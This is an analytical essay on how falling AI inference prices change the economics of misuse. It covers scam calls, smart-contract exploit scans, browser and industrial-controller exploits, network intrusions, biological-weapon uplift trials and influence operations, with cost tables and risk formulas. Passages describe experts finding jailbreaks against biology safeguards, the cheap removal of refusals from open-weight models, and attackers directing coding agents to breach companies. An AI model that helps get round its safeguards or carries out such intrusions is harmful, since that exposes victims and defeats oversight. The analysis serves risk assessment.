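| Cryptocurrency transfer | 40% | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Gmail password theft | 60% | $0.28 | $0.47 |
| Instagram password theft | 40% | $0.19 | $0.48 |
| Bank transfer | 20% | $2.51 | $12.55 |
| Gift cards for a fake tax official | 20% | $0.17 | $0.85 |

A member of the research team played a victim who believed everything, so these rates don't measure persuasion. If only one person in a hundred were that trusting, a successful bank transfer could cost up to $1,255 in inference. The real figure would be lower, since most people would hang up early. But at $1,255, a 50-fold price fall, to about $25, could decide whether the scam is profitable. The bank transfer is the most price-sensitive fraud in the table. These are 2024 prices, however, and some of the fall has already happened.

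In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), automated callers got sensitive information from 52% of participants. The share was 77% among people who had received no warning about disclosing information and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning. The callers used OpenAI's GPT and paid services for telephony, speech recognition and synthetic voices. Phone line fees need not fall with token prices, so part of the cost of a call may persist.

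### Searching for software flaws

Someone searching for flaws can run a cheap model against thousands of programs and ignore the failures, if success is easy to recognise. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), are an unusually clear case. Their code is usually public, and a simulator can test an exploit by checking whether the attacker's balance has grown.

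In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, ran two AI models on simulated copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found the same number of exploitable contracts, two, worth $3,694 together. The costs for OpenAI's GPT-5, the cheaper of the two models, were as follows:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Scan of all 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
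| Scan of one contract | $1.22 |
| Inference per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

For this scan, *p* was 2 in 2,849, or 0.07%, and *V* was $1,847, so the expected gain was about $1.30 per contract, compared with an inference cost of $1.22. The scan would have lost money if other costs had exceeded eight cents per contract.

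Few forms of misuse are this sensitive to the price of inference. A 50-fold fall in price would raise the profit per exploit from $109 to about $1,812. Even a modest saving matters because the margin is so thin. At half the price, the profit would have been $978 per exploit, about nine times the $109. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported roughly that discount for GLM-5.2.

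Lower prices would also make it worthwhile to search targets that hold less money. In their last stage of selection, Xiao and colleagues kept only the 2,849 of 23,500 contracts that had at least $1,000 in tradeable funds. At GPT-5's price, an exploit had to bring in $1,738 to cover the cost of the search that found it. After a 50-fold fall in price, $35 would be enough, and many of the contracts they discarded would be worth scanning.

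Lower prices also help people who cannot afford a long run of failures, even when attempts are profitable on average. Someone with $348 could have scanned a tenth of the contracts, with about an 18% chance of finding a vulnerable one. If prices fell tenfold, the same sum would pay for the full scan and raise the chance to about 86%. These odds are rough because they are based on only two finds.

Xiao and colleagues also found that models were becoming more efficient. Over four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%, so after six months an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits from the same computing budget. If that rate continued, the improvement would be 11-fold in a year, even without a cut in token prices. However, their figures do not quite agree. They give 65.8% elsewhere for the decline over the same period,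 and their average decline of 22% per generation would compound to a total fall of only about half over the three steps between generations.

A more capable model can also get more money out of the same flaw. In tests on contracts that real attackers had already robbed, GPT-5 used one flaw to take $1.12 million in simulated funds, and Claude Opus 4.5 used the same flaw to take $3.5 million. An attacker who chooses the cheapest model that can find a flaw may therefore lose more in stolen funds than they save on running the model.

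The same tests give a reason to doubt that cheap inference would greatly increase total losses. Three models together exploited 19 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, for up to $4.6 million. Two of the flaws accounted for 92% of that value. An attacker who expects to find a flaw worth millions will pay much more than $1.22 per scan, so high prices do little to protect the richest targets, and falling prices mainly add small thefts.

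Competition limits those gains as well. Four days after the models found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Someone else recovered the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. As more people search, each is less likely to find a flaw first, so *p* falls along with the price.

### Exploits for browsers and industrial equipment

The published examples for conventional software are single demonstrations rather than scans, so they give the cost of a success but not how many attempts failed. The elapsed times include the model's work and any human guidance.

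| Exploit | Model | Inference cost | Elapsed time | Cost after a 50-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated version of Chromium | Claude Opus | $2,283 | About a week | $46 |
| Adaptation from one industrial controller to another | An AI coding system | $536 | 8.5 hours | $11 |
| Known flaws in Chrome and related software | GLM-5.3-Flash | $20.40 | About 8 hours | $0.41 |
| Known flaws in a refrigeration controller | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About $6 | 28 minutes | $0.12 |

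Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron produced the most expensive exploit in April 2026. He attacked the chat program Discord's old copy of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. The work took 2.3 billion tokens and about 20 hours of his guidance, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*.

Fasano and colleagues built the $20.40 exploit, a figure based on Z.ai's own prices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* estimated that this sum buys 100 to 300 million tokens. On that estimate, the tokens were 5 to 15 times cheaper than Pedhapati's, and the exploit needed 8 to 23 times fewer of them. Together, these account for the 112-fold difference in cost, but the flaws and targets differed, so it doesn't measure how far prices fell between April and September.

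The human time required fell almost as much. If expert time is worth $100 an hour, Pedhapati's guidance cost $2,000 and the Anthropic researcher's 20 minutes cost about $33. The total, including inference, then drops from roughly $4,280 to $54. In the later case, human time already costs more than the model, and a further 50-fold fall in inference prices would reduce the total only to $34.

The cost of using AI to develop an exploit for industrial equipment depends heavily on the starting point. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used AI to adapt an existing exploit for one model of industrial controller to work on another. The tokens cost $535.74, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Forescout thinks the barrier is still high for this kind of device, but that the cost and expertise required could fall substantially.

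Claroty, another security firm, used a model to gain full control of a refrigeration controller in its laboratory for about $6. The firm had discovered and documented the flaws two months earlier, and its researchers had to correct the model when it pursued a wrong lead, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars*. The $6 therefore covers turning documented flaws into a working attack with expert help, but not discovering the flaws.

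Claroty ran the experiment after intruders had sabotaged the refrigeration of French supermarkets in October 2026. They hit about 700 stores, and the head of one chain expected national losses above "tens of millions of euros" in a day, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. Investigators have not established how the attackers got in or whether they used AI, and nobody has linked the controller model that Claroty tested to the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Cyberattack targets refrigerators at French supermarkets*. The $6 experiment therefore doesn't show that cheap AI caused the losses. Most of the affected equipment was so old that its maker, Danfoss, no longer supplied security updates.

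Claroty's chief technology officer, Amir Preminger, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* that he did not consider the attack sophisticated. If he is right, a competent person could probably have done it without AI, and the scarce factor was *V*, the wish to cause the damage. Cutting the cost from $6 to 12 cents would make no difference to someone with that motive. Access to a capable model could still have mattered if the attackers lacked the skill to do the work themselves.

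Existing methods also limit how much cheap AI affects the search for new flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the flaws that advanced models find, often at lower cost. For attackers with those skills, a price fall matters only once the model becomes cheaper than their current tools, but novices don't have that alternative.

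### Long intrusions

An intrusion into a company's network can take a model many hours and tens of millions of tokens, so inference costs more than for an email or a single contract, but the intrusion can also bring in much more money. On the earlier estimate of ten runs per success, at $46 a run, a successful intrusion has to yield $460 plus ten times the other costs of a run to break even. A large company's data could be worth far more than that to an extortionist, but a small shop's might not be.

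The price of inference therefore affects how small a victim an attacker can profitably target. If the other costs are $5 per run, a 50-fold fall in price lowers the minimum gain per successful attack from $510 to $59. If they are $500, it lowers the minimum from $5,460 to about $5,009, and small businesses remain unattractive targets. Real networks have defenders, so a success rate of one in ten is a high estimate. With one success in a hundred, each of these minimums would be ten times higher, and the fall in price would save the attacker more per success.

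Recent cases show that attackers find AI-assisted intrusions worthwhile at the prices of 2026 or earlier. SecurityWeek reported that between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in Monterrey. In October 2026, a criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described another attacker who was automating attacks on hundreds of organisations. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, recounts both cases in its newsletter.

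None of these accounts includes the attacker's bill for inference. At $460 per successful intrusion, breaking into 100 companies would cost $46,000, which an established gang could raise more easily than a lone beginner. If the price fell 50-fold, the total would be $920. Cheaper inference could let individuals run campaigns of this breadth, which only organised groups could afford before, as long as they do not have to supervise each intrusion.

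### Labour, cashing out and arrest

Sceptics can object that tokens are a small part of the cost of a crime. Criminals also have to guide the model and check its results, turn stolen data or cryptocurrency into usable money, and avoid the police. The strength of this objection depends on when they have to do each of these things.

Misuse is most limited when every attempt needs a person's attention. An article by the company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, reports that in the work behind the CyberGym benchmark, AI models produced 759 crashes that might have pointed to new flaws, and people who checked them confirmed nine. If each crash took 15 minutes to check, finding one flaw would take about 84 checks, or 21 hours of work. Cheaper inference would only add to the crashes waiting to be checked. Better models might reduce that backlog by making fewer false reports or checking their own results.

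Costs that arise only after a success add much less to the average cost of an attempt. Suppose that every successful smart-contract theft required $500 of extra labour. With a success rate of 0.07%, this would add 35 cents to the average cost of an attempt. GPT-5's scan would have made a loss in 2025, because its margin was only eight cents per contract. After a 50-fold fall in the price of inference, the scan would still make a profit of about 92 cents per contract, even with the extra labour.

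Cashing out has a similar effect, since intermediaries who launder money can take a share of the proceeds. If they kept half, each exploit would bring the thief $924, less than the $1,738 spent on inference to find it. If inference cost a fiftieth as much, the thief would make a profit of $889. A high cost of cashing out can therefore make the price of inference matter more, because it brings a profitable attack closer to breaking even.

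The risk of arrest can matter more than anything else to people within reach of the police. For someone who would pay $1 million to stay out of prison, a 1 in 100,000 chance of prison at every attempt is equivalent to losing $10 per attempt, about eight times the price of scanning a contract with GPT-5. But the risk is close to zero in a country that does not prosecute such crimes. It also does not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of attempts, since someone who has already robbed a thousand victims may add little to the risk by robbing one more.

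### Attackers who do not pay the posted price

Some criminals pay less than the posted price because they run models on stolen accounts. For them *c* may already be close to zero, so a public price cut changes little. But stolen access is less useful for long jobs, because the owner may notice a bill for billions of tokens and the provider can close the account in the middle of an intrusion. Cheap open-weight models therefore help these criminals more by being reliable than by saving them money.

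The price of running a model matters little to intelligence services and military hackers. A state that would spend millions of dollars to get into one network has no reason to care whether a run costs $85 or $1, and it could hire specialists before any model could do the work. Price could matter only if the state wanted to attack a very large number of targets at once, and even then it could probably pay 2026 prices.

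## Misuse that is limited by something other than price

Some harmful uses of a model take only a few questions. Suppose someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen asks a model 50 questions, each using 2,000 tokens including the answer. At GPT-4's 2023 price of $37.50 per million tokens, this would cost $3.75. A 50-fold price fall would reduce that to less than 8 cents, a saving too small to affect anyone's decision. Falling prices are therefore poor evidence about this kind of misuse, where the barriers are the model's refusals, the chance of getting caught and the work that remains after the model has answered.

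### Price, safeguards and monitoring

Cheap models often have weaker controls, so the effects of weak controls are easily mistaken for effects of price. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that DeepSeek's models would be ideal for a group seeking a weapon of mass destruction. They argue that the models are cheap to train, easy to run on local hardware and open to modification, so nobody can detect the misuse or enforce guardrails. This argument combines three things that can occur separately: a lower price per query, access without safeguards and access without monitoring. In the table, a jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

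| Change | Price per query | Safeguards | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer cuts the price of its own service | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A user finds a jailbreak for that service | Unchanged | Bypassed | The developer may still notice |
| The user moves to an open-weight model at a third-party host | Usually falls | Up to the host | Up to the host |
| The user runs the open-weight model at home | Depends on the hardware | The user can remove them | None |

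Getting past safeguards can cost far more than the queries. The UK AI Security Institute timed its experts finding jailbreaks that made two leading models answer requests related to biological misuse. This took 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, which was released six months later. At $100 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs $700, almost 190 times as much as the 50 questions. Most of that expense disappears with an open-weight model, because its trained refusals are cheap to remove.

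It is less clear how often safeguards stop people in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices were given biology problems to solve on a computer. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve both research and misuse. Providers may have allowed many of these requests deliberately, since students and scientists ask similar questions.

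Monitoring matters most for crimes that take a long time to prepare. A person who gets a harmful answer from a closed service leaves a record, and the provider or the police may have months to act on it. Pan and Cheng are right that this protection disappears when the model runs on the user's own machine. But a third-party host can choose to keep records of how its customers use an open model.

Price still has an indirect effect on both kinds of control. The largest open models need expensive machines, so smaller models and cheaper hardware let more people use AI without monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute notes that as a fixed capability becomes cheaper to develop, it becomes harder to ensure that every model with that capability has safeguards. Cutting the price of an existing service that has safeguards has neither effect.

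### What a biological weapon takes besides advice

Advice from a model was already affordable before the latest price falls. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from the Brookings Institution, Kyle Chan writes that several hundred dollars buys access to frontier models. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that scientists had already published protocols for most of the relevant techniques, some of them decades ago. But they cannot easily publish tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by practising under someone experienced. Even moving small volumes of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts.

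Cheaper tokens do not help with the other things someone working towards a weapon needs: materials, equipment, a place to work, practice, and secrecy for the whole project. Practice makes the project longer, and every purchase or failed experiment is another chance for someone to notice.

Olvera's later essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that help with some steps barely improves the overall odds. If a project has seven steps and each works half the time, it succeeds in 0.5⁷ = 0.8% of cases. Making one step certain raises that only to 1.6%. This assumes that AI helps with only a few steps. If a model raised every step from 50% to 70%, the project would succeed in about 8% of cases, ten times as often. Both calculations unrealistically treat the steps as independent and allow only one attempt at each, but they show why it matters whether models help with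 the physical work or only with the planning.

The answer may also differ between users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and the ability to carry out the work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. Insiders at a laboratory can bypass checks on people and materials, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. States gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, though a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

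Bioattacks are also rare because few people want to carry one out. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, those who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will remove this protection by giving intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. His concern is access to a capable model, and it would apply at almost any price an ordinary person could pay.

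### A randomised trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with the physical work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to work on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. Nobody gave them protocols or technical help.

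The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17% or lowering it to under 2%.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a commentary by the organisation that ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

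To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that models help at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but other results also suggest that models help. A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages, and this group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

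If the steps of a long project were independent, a gain of 1.4 times on each of three tasks would multiply to about 2.7 times overall. For the three core tasks together, however, the pooled analysis gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the per-task gains therefore probably exaggerates the benefit, perhaps because the same able people tend to succeed at every task.

Price did not affect these results, because participants used the models for free. The heaviest user used only 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would have cost about $53 at GPT-4's 2023 price. The 156 hours of laboratory time would be worth $3,120 at $20 an hour. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that providers use to block dangerous exchanges. Even so, access to them produced at best a modest improvement in completed work.

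It is unclear whether using the models more would have helped. In the trial, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers tested this. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures, and more capable or motivated people may ask more questions. Either way, a few million extra tokens would cost little compared with the laboratory.

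### Newer models

Models look far more useful in written tasks than they did in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models of 2025 scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments, or a little over 80% compared with the experts' 44%. In another of its studies, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the people with only the internet had written a feasible protocol, for example, 4.7 times the odds would correspond to 54% of those with models, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

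Zhang's novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone, again on computer-based tasks. With models, they also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But models alone often did better than novices using them. On one test of virology troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Novices therefore got only part of the benefit, perhaps because they did not know what to ask or which answers to trust.

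The usual explanation for the trial's weak result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge. This is consistent with both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a November 2026 analysis by the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, offers another explanation. It reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

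If novices mainly lacked practical skill, better models may help them only slowly. If wrong advice held them back, the trial may considerably understate how much a 2026 model can help a novice, and how much an open-weight model will help once it catches up. According to a separate analysis described by Chan and colleagues, tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than most assessments assume. The analysis showed that frontier models could accurately guide a user through a difficult virological procedure. Accurate guidance is necessary but may not be enough, and only a laboratory trial with people can show how much of it they manage to use.

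No such trial of 2026 models appears to exist yet. For novices' laboratory work, Chan and colleagues' September 2026 survey of uplift studies cites only the trial by Hong and colleagues, who warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models have improved, people are getting better at using them, and specialised biology systems now make fewer errors. But participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process, so a real project would have been harder.

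The newest models have had mixed results when tested without novice users. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that users who can supply such a hint will get more useful help from them than novices will.

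Automation could replace some of the manual skill. Chan and colleagues report experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions from o4-mini-high, one of OpenAI's smaller models. If robots can take over enough of the work, the price of laboratory equipment and services will matter more than the price of tokens.

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safety measures in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This precaution is compatible with the trial, because an effect that researchers fail to detect in 153 people may still be real, and a developer that waits for proof may act too late.

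The trial may be a better guide to open-weight models than to frontier models. Open models lag the frontier by four to eight months in general ability. If the lag is the same in biology, people could download models comparable to those in the trial by early 2026. An open model without safeguards would then have given a novice roughly the modest benefit that Hong and colleagues measured, around the time they published. Open models have improved since, and nobody has measured how much more they help.

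### Influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert attempt to change what people believe or how they act. Generating text for one is already very cheap, as it is for phishing. An operation also needs credible accounts, a way past the platforms' checks and attentive readers, and a further fall in price would not provide these.

The same limits apply to fabricated images and videos. In a reply to Chan in the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian argues that deepfakes do limited harm in isolation but become destabilising when used in a coordinated operation in a fragile political or social environment. On this view, the danger depends more on coordination and the state of the targeted society than on the cost of producing the material.

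Conversation could be more useful to a propagandist than posts, because a model can respond to each person's objections. The UK AI Security Institute measured people's political attitudes before and after they discussed an issue with a model. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than increasing its size. Smaller open models with this training could rival larger, more expensive ones.

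Small, cheap models can therefore persuade about as well as large ones, but only after someone has adapted them, which anyone with the weights can do. Inference was never a large expense. At $1 per million tokens, a conversation of 10,000 tokens costs one cent. If a propagandist also spends $1 on advertising or staff time to get each person to take part, a 50-fold fall in token prices cuts the total cost by about 1%.

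The experiments also leave out the hardest part of a real campaign, which is getting strangers online to read a message and keep replying, because the participants had agreed to take part. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A propagandist may not mind the errors, but they give opponents more false claims to expose.

A propagandist with a cheap open model does not automatically reach voters who use chatbots to research politics. Most people use chatbots from large companies, as Transformer notes, so the propagandist would have to influence those chatbots' answers or persuade people to switch, and cheaper tokens help little with either. In the UK AI Security Institute's survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.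 In the institute's experiments, using AI for political research increased belief in accurate information, and reduced belief in misinformation, about as much as searching the internet did. Other studies have found more harmful effects.

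## How risk grows with the number of people who can run a capability

When a capability becomes cheaper, more people can use it, but the resulting harm depends on who they are and how often they try. Suppose that *N* people can run a dangerous capability. The expected harm in a year is

*H* = *N* × *s* × *m* × *p* × *D*.

Here *s* is the share of those people who intend harm, *m* is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from one success. If 10,000 people can run the capability and one in 1,000 is malicious, there are ten attackers. If each makes five attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, one attack a year succeeds on average. If each success does $100,000 of damage, the expected harm is $100,000 a year.

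Because the factors multiply, a single factor close to zero can keep the harm small. Qi Haotian makes a similar point in his reply to Chan, where he argues that the gravest risks come from a combination of added skill, scale and weak oversight. A lower price directly affects *N* and *m*, and it can change the other factors by changing who the attackers are.

### Budgets and the number of capable actors

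How fast *N* grows depends on how many people have small budgets for each person with a large one. A simple assumption is that

*N* is proportional to *c*^(−*a*),

where *c* is the cost of running the capability. If ten times as many people can spend $100 as can spend $1,000, then *a* is 1, and *N* grows in step with the fall in price. A higher *a* means that budgets are more concentrated at the low end, so each price cut brings in more people.

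| Value of *a* | Growth in *N* if the price falls 10-fold | Growth in *N* if the price falls 50-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 7.1 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 354 times |

Economists describe the top of the income distribution with the same formula, usually with exponents between about 1.5 and 3. The amounts people would spend on an attack may be distributed quite differently, and nobody seems to have measured *a* for would-be attackers.

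The formula also stops working at low prices. A full run of Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's simulated network cost $85, which most adults in rich countries could afford. Cutting that to $1 would add few people in those countries, so *a* is close to zero in that range. Once running costs are this low, *N* grows mainly when someone publishes the weights of a capable model. Mother Jones describes the fear that every hacker will soon have a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview. That fear is more about open weights than prices.

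### Harms that add up and harms that need one success

Losses from fraud add up. If 1,000 fraudsters steal $20,000 each, victims lose $20 million, and another 1,000 equally successful fraudsters would double that. The total changes gradually, so banks and police can see it rising and respond.

For some harms, one success is enough. An engineered virus that spreads from person to person could cause most of its damage after a single release. What matters then is the probability that at least one person succeeds. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *q* of causing the disaster in a given year, everyone fails with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the probability of disaster is

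1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

The table uses a *q* of 1 in 10,000 for illustration.

| Capable actors | Chance of disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

While the number of actors, *N*, is small, the risk grows almost in proportion to it, so a restriction that halves *N* roughly halves the risk. At 100,000 actors, halving *N* lowers the risk only to 99.3%. A restriction that some actors evade can therefore be valuable early on and nearly useless later. The risk also accumulates over time. If 100 actors keep the capability for ten years, the total chance of disaster reaches 9.5%.

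### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this line of thought to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mix of benefit and harm), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

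A real nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. His "easy nukes" thought experiment supposes that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Governments would have had to take ordinary materials away from everyone or lose their cities. Nobody knew before doing the physics that a bomb would be harder to make than that.

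Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody can be confident it is false.

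In the model's terms, Bostrom assumes that *s* is never zero. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, there are about 8,000 of them. But the harm from easy nukes adds up across attackers. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so each of the 8,000 would have to kill 150,000 people on average to reach that threshold, whereas one person with a pandemic virus would be enough.

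Cheap AI differs from Bostrom's "easy nukes" because price is only one barrier to misuse. In his thought experiment, anyone who wants a bomb can build one and nothing can stop the explosion, so *p* is close to 1. Someone who asks a cheap model about a pathogen still needs materials, laboratory skill and secrecy. A falling inference price brings the world closer to Bostrom's scenario only where inference is most of what an attacker needs.

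Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier expressed a similar worry in a joke known as "Moore's Law of Mad Science": every eighteen months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. People usually quote the joke without a source. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he makes a closely related argument, that cheaper computing lets people build AI with less understanding of how it works.

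If we take the joke literally, ability plays the same role as money in the model above. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If destroying the world took an IQ of 145, about 1 person in 740 could do it. After 22.5 years the threshold would be 130, and 1 in 44 could do it, about 17 times as many. The next 15-point drop would increase the number only sevenfold. As with budgets, the growth rate falls once the threshold reaches ordinary people.

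### How many people want to cause harm

Terrorism data suggest that very few people want to kill strangers. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2020, or about 4,000 a year. That is less than one attack per million people each year. Even if ten people took part in each attack and nobody took part twice, fewer than ten in a million would have been involved each year. Most adults could get knives, vehicles and the ingredients of simple explosives throughout this period, so a lack of means can't explain the low number.

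These figures make a *q* of 1 in 10,000 look far too high for an ordinary user. Suppose one user in 100,000 is willing to cause a disaster and a willing user has a 1% chance of success in a year. Then *q* is 1 in 10 million. The annual risk is 0.1% with 10,000 users and reaches 63% only with 10 million. Popular open-weight models could plausibly have that many users. A *q* of 1 in 10,000 might still fit a specialised tool that mostly attracts people looking for a weapon.

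However, the data include only people who acted, so they leave out anyone who would have acted if a more destructive method had been available. They also cover mostly attacks with limited political aims, and people who want to kill as many as possible are much rarer. The best-known group of this kind is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. It had thousands of members, plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Aum shows that groups with this intent can exist, and that intent, money and education together may not be enough to produce a working biological weapon.

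People with scarce skills may also be less likely to want to cause harm, because they usually have good careers to lose. If so, the need for skill has screened out malicious people especially well, and Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection. But the link between skill and good intent is not reliable. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamist extremists. The FBI concluded that a scientist in the US Army's biodefence programme had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

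For profitable crimes, *s* is much higher. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, reporting losses of more than $16 billion. These complaints come from victims, and one gang can defraud thousands of people, so the number of criminals is unknown. But the figures leave little doubt that many people will commit fraud when it is cheap and fairly safe. The number of people able to commit a crime is therefore a better guide to future fraud than to future mass killing.

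### Less skilled newcomers

People who gain access only after the price falls are probably less skilled than those who had it before. If 900 newcomers join 100 experts who can already run a capability, *N* grows tenfold. But if the newcomers succeed a tenth as often, they add only as many successes as 90 experts would, and harm rises by a factor of 1.9.

AI also narrows that difference. OALABS, a group of security researchers, recovered more than 1,000 sessions from a server where an attacker had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude found exposed services and possible flaws, wrote the exploit code and collected the results. Without such a tool, the attacker would presumably have had little chance of breaching even one company.

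A known breach is weak evidence about the average newcomer, because newcomers who fail rarely appear in reports. But the known cases probably also make attackers in general look less competent than they are, because careful attackers are harder to find. Researchers found this attacker's sessions because the server was compromised, and they often discover other attackers because they left their control panels open to the internet.

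### Attackers who depend on the same flaw

The disaster formula assumes that people succeed or fail independently. In practice, many of them use the same model, the same tool or the same flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular method works at all, and that if it does, each person who tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The average *q* is still 1 in 10,000, but the results differ:

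| Capable actors | Independent attempts | Attempts that all rely on one method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.95% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |

The fact that everyone uses the same method barely matters with 100 people, but with 10,000 it keeps the risk at 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the method fails for everyone. Repeating a useless method next year adds no risk, but a new model may suggest a different one, which adds another chance of success.

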